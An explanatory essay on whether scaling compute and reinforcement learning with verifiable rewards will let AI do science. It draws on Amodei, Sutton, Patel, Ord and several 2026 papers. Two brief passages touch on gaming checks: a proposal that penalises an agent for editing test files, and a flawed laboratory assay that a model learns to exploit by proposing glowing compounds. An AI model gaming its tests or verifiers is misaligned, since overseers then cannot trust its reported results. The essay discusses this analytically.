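# Will more compute be enough for AI to do science, or are new methods needed?

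## How reasoning models are trained, and what "scaling alone" means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. What it produces depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their strongest models in two main stages. They first train a network to predict text, and then train it further, by reinforcement learning, on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models of this kind have begun to settle open research problems. According to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, in autumn 2026 OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute singled out in 2000, and then published solutions to more than 300 open questions in a single day.

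Some researchers expect that using this approach on a larger scale will lead to research-level science in general. Others think that most sciences give too little feedback to train on, or that language models lack a capacity that discovery needs. Part of this disagreement is real, and part arises because people use "scaling" to mean quite different things.

### What developers can make larger

Developers can scale up pretraining, the reinforcement learning that follows it, the computing power a finished model uses on each problem, and the number of copies that work together.

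During pretraining, a network processes a very large body of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the piece that came next. Engineers track progress by the loss, which is roughly the average negative logarithm of that probability on text the network has not seen before, so a lower loss means better predictions. The model at the end of this stage is called the base model. Much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in the amount of pretraining, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

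OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks pretraining produces the intelligence that the other techniques mostly harness. To support this view, Pachocki (2026) published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the loss, or prediction error, of successive OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the first solutions to open mathematical problems came from a model with a loss of about 0.76, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. However, the test set is small, and at least one critic, Toby Ord, suspects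 that the acceleration is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that but does not rule it out.

Models improved a great deal during the long flat stretch in that curve. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and made its gains over those 18 months by training that base further. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

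Most of that further training was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). In an older form of reinforcement learning, a second network trained on human preferences scored the model's answers. RLVR replaces that network with a verifier, which is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, such as a unit test for code, a known answer, a proof checker, or in principle a laboratory measurement. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in this way to write out long reasoning before it answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, only 3.75% of what it had used for pretraining. It also notes that OpenAI increased its reinforcement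 learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

Inference compute is the computing power a trained model uses to work on a problem. Increasing it allows longer reasoning or more attempts without changing the model's parameters. It can partly substitute for training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that when a model can solve a task with more inference compute, adding it is often more efficient than doing more reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also lets a model do tasks that it previously could not do with any amount of inference compute.

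Finally, developers can run many copies of a model at once as agents, which use software tools, take many steps on their own, and divide up the work. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam concludes from the experiments so far that extra agents mostly add speed, that they help less with problems that were too hard for a few agents, and that the gains shrink quickly as more are added.

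### One training step, with numbers

Take a mathematics problem with a known answer and let the model attempt it eight times. The attempts differ because the model draws each next piece of text partly at random. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to an attempt whose final answer matches and 0 to the rest. Suppose two succeed. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the training program subtracts that average from each attempt's own reward:

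- a correct attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- a wrong attempt gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Researchers call this difference the advantage. The program then changes the parameters to make the text of the correct attempts more probable, with a weight of 0.75, and the text of the wrong ones less probable, with a weight of 0.25. The total weight is the same in both directions, since 2 × 0.75 and 6 × 0.25 both equal 1.5. The model becomes slightly more likely to use the reasoning that worked on this problem, and perhaps on similar ones. The program then moves on to other problems. Khatri and colleagues used sixteen attempts per problem and 48 problems per step. Many recipes also divide the advantage by the spread of the rewards, which would make the weights here about +1.73 and −0.58, but this made little difference in Khatri and colleagues' comparison.

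Every piece of text in an attempt receives the same push, so a sound derivation and a lucky guess after muddled reasoning both earn +0.75. This is a weakness for assigning credit, but some researchers think such a thin signal also helps. In a conversation published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, argued that training on worked examples forces a model to match every word, so noise swamps what matters, whereas reinforcement learning passes on a single bit, right or wrong. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), a Chinese report of the same conversation, Millidge also gave much of the credit to an intermediate stage, in which developers train the model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning text, bringing it about 80% of the way before reinforcement learning starts.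 Describing training as two stages is therefore a simplification.

The program reinforces only the model's own successes. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the way a model solves problems. They gave 240 questions, sixteen times each, to a base model and to the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics, then sorted the responses by approach. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's sixteen responses to the same question. Sixteen samples per question are too few to determine whether these approaches were new or the base model already used them, but rarely.

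Now suppose that all eight attempts fail. Every reward is 0, the average is 0, and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. The program has nothing to push up or down, and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The same happens when all eight succeed, since 1 − 1 is also 0, but then there is little left to learn.)

How often this happens follows from a formula in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If each attempt succeeds with probability p and there are G attempts, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

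1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With eight attempts and p = 0.25, about 90% of groups give the model something to learn from. With p = 0.01 about 8% do, and with p = 0.001 fewer than 1% do. A developer with enough money can make up for a small p by making more attempts. When p is exactly zero, the expression is zero for every G, so spending more on attempts doesn't help.

Some recipes include a separate term that keeps the model close to its starting point. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that this term still acts when the rewards are all equal. The parameters may then drift, and the model can even get worse at hard problems, although it learns nothing from the reward.

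Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, deliberately created a case in which every attempt earned zero reward. They gave a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the task of finding a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each, which it never managed at the start. Plain reinforcement learning failed, as did three more elaborate methods designed for scarce rewards. Two of these score the intermediate steps of an attempt by checking how often attempts that continue from each step succeed, and none did. The researchers then mixed in an equal number of smaller networks, with five branches of five points. The model learned these and then the large ones with the same algorithm. Much smaller networks did not help, because after practice on two-branch examples the model often explored two branches and stopped. The obstacle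 follows from simple arithmetic and holds for any task, but one toy task and one small model leave open how well the remedy works for proofs or programs.

### Two senses of "scaling alone"

In the strict sense, scaling means enlarging a training recipe without otherwise changing it. Khatri and colleagues provide a nearly pure example, since they increased compute by running more passes over the same set of problems. The growth of pretraining from GPT-1 to GPT-4 comes close, although the developers also had to find much more text.

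In the loose sense, scaling also includes new tasks, better data and the engineering needed to keep a larger training run working. SemiAnalysis counts building new practice tasks as part of scaling up reinforcement learning. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* uses the term even more loosely, attributing every advance from GPT-2 to GPT-6 to scale. The essay draws on computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods that exploit computing power eventually outperform methods with human knowledge built in by hand.

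On the strict reading the essay's claim is false, because between GPT-4 and GPT-6 the companies added RLVR, which trains a model on checked attempts rather than on predicting text. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to what came after pretraining. Those three years can be cited as evidence that scale is enough, since the companies put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning and it worked, or that new methods are needed, since they had to think of it first.

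Several disagreements about whether scaling is enough are only about what to call "scaling". Two people may agree on what OpenAI did between 2023 and 2025, and on what would have happened had it only enlarged its pretraining runs, and still disagree about whether to call the result scaling. The same goes for whether a company that commissions a thousand new practice tasks is scaling. Other questions are about facts. Would the score keep rising if the budget grew tenfold and nobody changed the task list or the code? Can anyone write a verifier for the work in question? If each new field needs its own tasks, who builds them, and how fast? Someone who says "scale is enough" and includes a thousand hand-built tasks is predicting something different from someone who means only chips, and should expect a different pace of progress.

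For the larger question, the most useful definition of "scaling alone" falls somewhere between the two senses. Scaling alone means using more compute, data, training tasks and running copies while keeping the same kind of training. A new method changes what a system learns from, how it learns or how it represents the world, in a way that more compute would not itself provide. Some cases are close to the boundary between the two.

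A new training environment is a set of tasks together with the software the model acts in and a verifier. It fails the strict test because somebody had to build it, but it counts as scaling alone as long as the model still learns from attempts that pass or fail. Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments with smaller networks also count, because they changed only the data. That change decided whether the model learned anything at all, which is a good reason not to treat adding tasks as a minor change. An environment that rewarded a model for ideas another model found promising would not count, because nothing outside the two models would determine whether an attempt had succeeded.

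In a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, a computer checks every step of a proof. Building Lean took years of human work, and more compute alone would not have produced it. With a proof checker as the verifier, the training step above stays the same, except that it tests whether the proof compiles instead of whether the answer matches. Developers can therefore also train models on problems to which nobody knows the answer. Training more on such problems is scaling alone, although building the checker was not.

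In the simplest case, a team of 10,000 agents with the same parameters is a large amount of inference compute. If the agents work independently and each has one chance in 10,000 of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. If each has one chance in a million, it is about 1%. If each has no chance, more attempts don't help, as in training. In every case, something must also pick out the good attempt from the others. A team that divides a problem into parts and shares partial results can do better, and its rules for doing so are engineering, which counts as scaling in the loose sense but not the strict one. Updating the parameters with the team's experience, so that every copy permanently improved, would be continual learning, which is a new method.

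*RLVP* (2026) comes closest to the line between scaling alone and new methods, with a proposal to score the path as well as the outcome. A model that is trying to fix a bug earns a small bonus for running the tests or making measurable progress, and a penalty for destructive commands or for editing the test files. Four failed attempts can then get different scores, which gives the training program differences to learn from. Unlike the step scores that Prakash and Buvanesh tried, these scores do not depend on any attempt succeeding. But the model may learn only good working habits, which can fall well short of a solution. It matters little how the proposal is classified. Strictly, it is a new method because it changes what the system learns from, but the check is still a program and the update rule hardly changes.

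### Four grades of scientific work

"Doing science" needs as much care as "scaling". At least four kinds of work go by that name.

The most bounded task is answering a question that someone else has posed. OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 such open questions in a single day, and a proof settles each of them.

Next is carrying out a project towards an aim that people have set, which involves planning experiments, running them, reading the results and deciding what to do next. AutoCog, the system in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), designed psychological experiments, collected data from human participants, compared competing explanations and revised its theories without a researcher stepping in. People still decided what counted as a good theory, what form it could take and what space to search.

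AutoCog left the choice of question to them. Charlie O'Neill of the company Baseten, another of the three researchers in Patel's conversation, separated research with a measurable target from open-ended science, in which nobody can specify the target beforehand. The example in 张's report is the origin of GPT. DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games when Alec Radford chose to train a network to predict the next piece of text, and according to O'Neill, no optimisation process led to that choice. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) adds that producing a correct new result is not especially hard, but producing an interesting and important one is, and that what a research community finds important depends partly on fashion and its members' sense of beauty.

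The last is inventing a concept or theory, such as natural selection, or gravity as the curvature of spacetime. The roboticist Ross King, whose machine Adam made discoveries about yeast by forming hypotheses and testing them in a laboratory, argues that this depends on representation, because a scientist can discover only what its language lets it represent. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) judges that present systems mostly work with hypothesis languages that people have fixed in advance, and that they rarely rebuild their own conceptual foundations.

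More compute could be enough for one of these and not for the next, mainly because the means of checking changes. A posed question often comes with a way to test the answer. A project produces a result, but the result doesn't show which of the hundreds of decisions behind it were good. It may take years of work by other people to show whether a question was worth asking, and a new concept may not fit the tests that came with the old ones. Reinforcement learning needs a verifier, so its success where checking is easy is only weak evidence that it will work where nobody has one.

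In practice, too, AI does some parts of research better than others. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, told Patel that a model which writes far more code than a person does not make a researcher a hundred times more productive, because the work stalls wherever the model's judgement is weaker or it cannot check itself. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open mathematics and search model, rates the autonomy of AI in the model's own development on a scale of one to five. Running experiments and deployment reached level four, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm was at level two and never went above three. These are the contributors' own ratings of one project, but the gap is wide and occurs within a single team using the same tools. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, concludes more generally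 that a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgement.

The four also do not form a simple progression. Solving a given problem may require a new concept, and AutoCog proposes limited theories without choosing its own questions. For this reason, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) replaces a single level of autonomy with separate questions about who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who carries it out and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. King keeps a single six-level scale but insists that it measures only how much people intervene. A laboratory system with a fixed aim may make an important discovery, and a fully independent one may produce trivial or incorrect work.

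## The case that more compute is enough

The best-known historical argument for relying on compute is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in one field after another. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which pleased them and helped for a while. Then progress levelled off, and a general method that could use far more computing power eventually overtook their work.

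The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed features such as edges. Sutton's explanation is that computing power keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan each project as if the supply were fixed, which makes adding human knowledge look like almost the only way to do better. Search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to improve indefinitely as compute grows, so Sutton wants researchers to build in only methods for making discoveries and let programs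 make the discoveries themselves.

This history supports scaling alone less than people often suppose. It shows which kind of method wins, but somebody still has to find the method. Go programs needed more than a faster version of the 1997 chess program, which relied little on learning. They also had to learn from self-play how good a position was. All four fields also had a fairly clear measure of success, since a player wins or loses and a transcript either matches the speaker's words or doesn't. The history therefore gives little guidance about work that nobody can score.

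The lesson also does not by itself favour language models. Patel asked Sutton about this in a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. Sutton answered that language models do exploit massive computation, but that they also take in a great deal of human knowledge and are limited to the text available on the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them, which would be another instance of the lesson. Patel suggested starting with a language model and adding learning from experience. Sutton replied that researchers could have started from human knowledge in every earlier case too, but that in practice this had always turned out badly. He speculated that people get locked into that approach.

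Today's reasoning models are evidence against Sutton on that point, because they began as text predictors and then improved greatly through trial and error. But he had already said that mathematics is different, because finding a proof means working out the consequences of assumptions, which resembles ordinary planning, whereas a system has to learn how the physical world behaves from the world itself. The proofs of 2026 don't contradict this part of his view.

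### The Big Blob of Compute

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is much more confident about language models. In 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and in February 2026, in an interview that Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that he still held it. According to the hypothesis, clever techniques matter very little beside a short list of things:

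1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which must cover a broad range
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective that can keep scaling
6. two technical matters, the sixth and seventh on his list, that keep the numbers inside the network stable during training

An objective is whatever training pushes a model to do better at, such as predicting text or reaching a goal. The reward for reaching a goal may come from a firm check, as in mathematics and code, or from something more subjective, such as human preferences. Amodei therefore sees reinforcement learning as a second objective for the same blob of compute. Reinforcement learning still changed what the models learned from, though, and his list doesn't rule out another such change.

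The case that more compute is enough rests on observed trends, because nobody has derived the hypothesis from theory. In 2023 Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there was still no satisfying explanation of why scaling works and that it was almost entirely an empirical fact. By his account, pretraining still yields gains, and performance on a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks rises in a log-linear way, which means that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. If a model scores 40% after a certain amount of training and 50% after ten times as much, it should score 60% after a hundred times as much. How much further scores can rise therefore depends on how many more tenfold increases a company can afford.

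Amodei answers doubts about breadth by comparing reinforcement learning with the early GPT models from his years at OpenAI. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text, about a billion words as he remembers it, and doing better on that text did little for other tasks. Skills that nobody had trained appeared only with GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the internet. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it could continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression. He thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

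Sceptics can accept every item on the list and still doubt that it will produce scientists, because they think most sciences lack broad data and a scalable objective. Others reject the hypothesis itself. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

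### The argument from checkable parts

To get from the hypothesis to science, its supporters need several further claims:

- Reinforcement learning works wherever something can check success.
- Much of science breaks down into parts that something can check.
- Skill gained on those parts carries over to the parts that nobody can check.
- Persistence and breadth of knowledge make up for whatever insight a model still lacks.

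If all of these hold, companies need more chips and more practice tasks, and no new method.

There is good evidence that AI is easier to train on tasks whose solutions are easy to check, a claim the AI researcher Jason Wei calls "verifier's law". In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei (2025) argued that a task suits training when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. He expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem with all these properties. One such problem is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. Google's AlphaEvolve worked on it by proposing answers, scoring them and improving the best.

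Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed. This is partly a selection effect, as Wei's own remarks suggest, because benchmarks that are slow or noisy to check rarely become popular. The law also covers only tasks that are possible to solve, and a model learns nothing from a verifier when every attempt fails. Still, people can extend the law's range by doing work beforehand that makes tasks easier to check, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or a good set of tests for code.

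It is less certain that much of science breaks down into parts that can be checked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thinks more tasks can be checked than it seems, because one can check a task's components and then their combination. Software engineering is the best example so far, since a program can test each function and then the assembled product. Patel objected that engineers also write long memos about where a product should go, which no test can score. Amodei replied that this is the company's job, not the engineer's.

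That reply works for software because somebody else in the company decides what to build. In science, choosing what to pursue is a large part of the work. Amodei himself gave a fundamental discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, as an example of something hard to verify. Parts of CRISPR are easy to verify. A program can check whether a guide sequence matches its target, and a laboratory can test whether the enzyme cuts DNA at the right place. But a biologist could not have learned from either check beforehand that an odd immune system in bacteria deserved years of study.

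Combining the parts is a separate problem. If a project has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, the project succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. Checks between steps help a great deal because the model can repeat a failed step, but an error in one unchecked step can spoil everything after it. Extending the pattern from software to the experimental sciences is therefore mostly extrapolation.

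The argument depends most on transfer, the claim that skill at tasks whose results can be checked carries over to tasks whose results can't. Amodei says Anthropic already sees substantial transfer, and Mowshowitz agrees that models often work well outside the tasks they trained on, though less well than inside them. A plausible mechanism is that long, checkable projects reward a model for reading instructions closely, noticing its earlier mistakes and not settling for work that only looks good enough. Those habits would help a chemist as much as a programmer. It is harder to see how they would teach a model which questions are worth asking, since someone has already chosen the question in the training tasks.

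Published evidence of transfer mostly concerns similar tasks. In *Corecraft*, for example, training on simulated customer support brought modest gains on two outside benchmarks for AI agents. Amodei gives about 90% odds that there will be a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and the one fundamental doubt he names is about work that can't be verified. If the hypothesis falls short, he expects a partial failure, in which models master everything that can be checked and much, but not all, of the rest.

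### Persistence instead of insight

The best evidence for the remaining claim, that persistence and breadth can stand in for insight, came in 2026. In August the philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that AI systems were starting to automate proof, but that there was very little evidence that they could ask powerful questions or open new fields. He concluded that proof is only one part of mathematics. In November Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, accepted Ord's observation but drew the opposite lesson, since AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours without either ability. Patel attributes such successes to extreme persistence and a superhuman capacity to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

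This shows that a model doesn't need to come up with a deep question if someone supplies one, and mathematicians had already picked out the Millennium problems as worth solving. Supplying the question can be a large share of the work. Ord notes that more mathematical statements fit on a single line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that went through them in order, proving each true one in a microsecond, would not reach the famous ones before the stars burned out. He also counts the bits in a theorem, which is a question plus its answer. The answer to a yes-or-no question adds only one bit, so nearly all the information is in the question. But bits measure how much information it takes to state something, not how hard it is to find, so the count doesn't show that asking is harder than proving.

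Patel's best example of what persistence could do is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which dates from 2017. Patel reports that the researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen the uses of attention, its central component. If Douglas is right, the transformer was a combination that anyone could have found by searching widely enough, even though it looks like a leap.

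Ord draws a different conclusion from a similar example. The key ideas of curved, higher-dimensional and fractal geometry required no advanced knowledge, and someone could have explained them to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. On Patel's reading, such a gap is an opportunity for a tireless searcher, but Ord takes it as a sign that having all the ingredients is far from enough. The two cases differ in how a searcher would recognise success. A researcher who tried a transformer could train it and compare its score with the old design's, but a geometer would have had no test to show that curved space was a good idea. Persistence can replace insight where candidates can be scored, so this claim depends on the one about checking and doesn't by itself extend to problems without such a test.

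Patel says that mathematicians mainly want new understanding, and that the idea of topology matters far more to them than the answer to any particular conjecture. AI companies, by contrast, mainly want to know whether a training recipe works. He therefore expects persistence to automate AI research first, and automated AI research to bring the other fields within reach by 2030. His prediction about what scaling leads to allows for new methods, provided that AI finds them.

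### Whether models need to learn on the job

A person who joins a laboratory gets better over months, but a language model's parameters stay the same after release. Patel pressed Amodei on this, using the example of a video editor who knows a client's taste and audience after six months. Patel has tried for years to use models for simple text tasks, and still hires people because he can't teach a model to improve at them.

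Amodei answered that two things that already scale may be enough. One is breadth, since a trained model already knows more about most subjects than any one person. The other is in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from the text in front of it without changing its parameters. A context of a million tokens, or pieces of text, holds as much as a person might read in days or weeks. His evidence was coding, where a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads it into its context. Patel replied that code is unusual because the codebase is a written record of the work, and few other jobs have one.

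This exchange matters more for science than for video editing. Papers and data are also a written memory, but a research group may never write down much of what it knows, such as which approaches it abandoned and why. Amodei proposes longer contexts as the remedy, and regards lengthening them as an engineering problem. Patel pointed out that contexts had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo, but had then stayed in roughly the same range for two years, and that users reported worse results as contexts filled up.

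Amodei said he did not know for sure whether the existing approach would be enough for his country of geniuses and that there might be gaps, but he was certain it would generate trillions of dollars in revenue. Revenue on that scale could come from coding and office work, so it would be weak evidence that AI can do research. He also saw a good chance that continual learning would arrive within a year or two, though he treats it as a second route rather than a requirement. Mowshowitz is less interested in it, partly because companies replace their models so often that he wonders what would happen to what each model had learned.

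### Why companies still train one task at a time

The hardest fact to reconcile with this case is that AI companies pay specialist firms to build practice environments for particular skills, such as navigating a website or making a financial model in Excel. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel, who was more sceptical then than he is now, argued that either models will soon learn such skills on the job, and the effort is pointless, or they won't, and human-level AI is not close.

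Reed (2026) takes the objection further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that models become good at what they practise. They can outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Reed quotes Zhengdong Wang, who says models used to gain "bundles of capabilities with each scale", while now people work to unlock each one. Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, says each one takes one engineer a week, working to fix a failure they have found in a leading model. Reed also complains that Amodei kept returning to a loose analogy with GPT-2 when Patel repeatedly pressed him.

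Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, said the company doesn't build environments to teach every skill, just as it doesn't use pretraining to show a model every way of putting words together. It wants enough variety for a general ability to emerge. Estimates in Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) support the idea that companies don't yet have that variety. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* calculates that the 600,000 mathematics problems used for DeepSeek-R1 amount to about six years of continuous human work, at five minutes each. The text behind GPT-3 would take people tens of thousands of years to write. Reinforcement learning with a thousand times DeepSeek's compute, about as much as leading companies were then using for pretraining, would need about 10,000 years' worth of tasks. Barnett and his colleagues agree with the critics that current training generalises poorly, but they expect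 that to change once it spans thousands of varied environments.

On that estimate, building environments by hand isn't in itself a sign of failure. Five thousand of them, at an engineer-week each, would take about 100 engineer-years, which a large AI company can easily afford. How well skills transfer between environments matters more. If transfer is strong, a model that has practised in a thousand environments should already do better in a new one. If it is weak, each week of engineering adds one skill, and the list of skills that science requires has no obvious end. Spending on environments doesn't show which is true, because a company may simply want its model to be reliable with spreadsheets this year. The mathematical results don't show it either, because companies train directly on mathematics.

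The analogy with GPT-2 is weakest on the supply of training material. Pretraining had a cheap, broad supply of text because people had already written the internet, but someone has to build a verifier for every practice task. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding tasks under the same rules leaves agents brittle when the rules change, so developers should create more sets of rules. Barnett and colleagues propose using existing software to get enough tasks. A model would try to reproduce a program from a detailed specification, and the original program would act as the verifier. This could supply an enormous number of checkable tasks, but all of them would be software. Barnett and colleagues work for Mechanize and so gain if companies buy more environments, yet even they doubt that this would be the last step. They expect the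 resulting models to complete very complex projects from precise specifications but still fall short of people's open-ended abilities.

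## The case that science gives too little feedback to train on

Barnett and colleagues' plan to turn existing software into practice tasks works because the original program can grade every attempt. A biologist has no such program to grade a hypothesis about a disease. Some sceptics therefore accept that reinforcement learning works wherever attempts can be graded, and doubt only that attempts in science can be.

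Patel's 2026 essay *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* disputes the common argument that AI will be unusually good at science because science is verifiable and AI has done so well in coding and mathematics, where checks are quick. Scientific claims are often harder to check. Laboratory tests are slow and expensive, though a rich company can pay for them. Their results are noisy and settle only part of a question, and repeating the tests only partly fixes this. Scientists may also not agree on any test of a new theory for decades, and more money would do little to change that.

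### Tests that take a week instead of a second

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants a million graded attempts and can run a thousand checks at once, which makes a thousand rounds. The rounds would take about 17 minutes if each check lasts one second, and about 19 years if each lasts one week.

If the developer bought enough laboratory capacity to run 100,000 checks at once, the same million attempts would take ten weeks. But each step of reinforcement learning should use attempts from the latest version of the model, and ten rounds of checks give only ten fresh batches, compared with a thousand in the slower plan. The training program can update the model several times from one batch, but the attempts become out of date as the model changes. The length of a single experiment therefore limits how fast the model can learn, even if the developer has unlimited money.

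Zitnik and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast for biology in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. In mathematics, checking a candidate costs almost nothing, so methods that generate and score huge numbers of them have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, and a system has to reason over days to months. Even so, laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems.

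Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 researchers in the US and Britain, who reported saving about seven hours a week with AI (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). Nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These are the researchers' own estimates, but a backlog is what we would expect if AI speeds up ideas more than experiments.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is often cited as proof that AI can do science. Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing who now writes about how science works, told Patel that AlphaFold's success came mainly from collecting data. Over several decades, laboratories spent several billion dollars determining about 180,000 protein structures, or more than $10,000 each. Fitting the model afterwards cost a tiny fraction of that.

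This example also shows that a field can pay to collect feedback. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, a forecast written after AI first reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, links easy checking to fast progress, as Wei's law does. It also predicts that companies will eventually pay for slow real-world feedback on tasks that matter enough, and it allows two to five years or more for building the means to collect that feedback. The forecast is about the economy in general, but its reasoning also applies to questions such as protein structure, where each measurement answers the same question about a new case. It applies less well to experiments that a laboratory designs once, for one hypothesis.

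### Results that settle only part of the question

Noise in test results makes the shortage of feedback worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. The laboratory test passes 80% of the true ones and, by chance, 5% of the false ones. Then 40 true hypotheses and about 48 false ones pass, so more than half of the rewards go to false hypotheses.

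Reinforcement learning can still work despite errors of this sort. A true hypothesis earns an average reward of 0.8 and a false one 0.05, so over enough attempts the training still favours the true ones. But the errors mean it needs more attempts, and the laboratory can't run many. Retesting the 88 that passed would leave about 32 true hypotheses and 2 false ones, but it would add a week to every round.

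Systematic errors do more damage than random ones. Some compounds glow by themselves, and a test that detects binding by a glow will pass them whether they bind or not. A model trained on this test would learn to propose glowing compounds, and repeating the test would give the same wrong result. A proof checker can have bugs too, but once a programmer fixes a bug, it no longer affects later proofs.

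Even a clean measurement may leave the main question open. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an "ether wind", an effect of the Earth's movement through the medium that physicists thought carried light, and found none. Nielsen told Patel that this ruled out some theories of the ether but not others, though textbooks often present it as the end of the ether. Michelson believed in the ether for the rest of his life, and the physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept it by supposing that motion through it shortens objects. A verifier could have graded the claim "there is an ether wind" in 1887, but the grade would not have shown which of the remaining theories a model should work on.

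### Theories that nobody could grade at the time

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published a theory in which the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Astronomers had by then spent more than a thousand years refining Ptolemy's system, which has the Earth at the centre. Patel argues that Copernicus's theory predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's. The mathematician Terence Tao said the same to Patel in *Terence Tao* (2026), and added that the Sun-centred theory became more accurate only when Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses.

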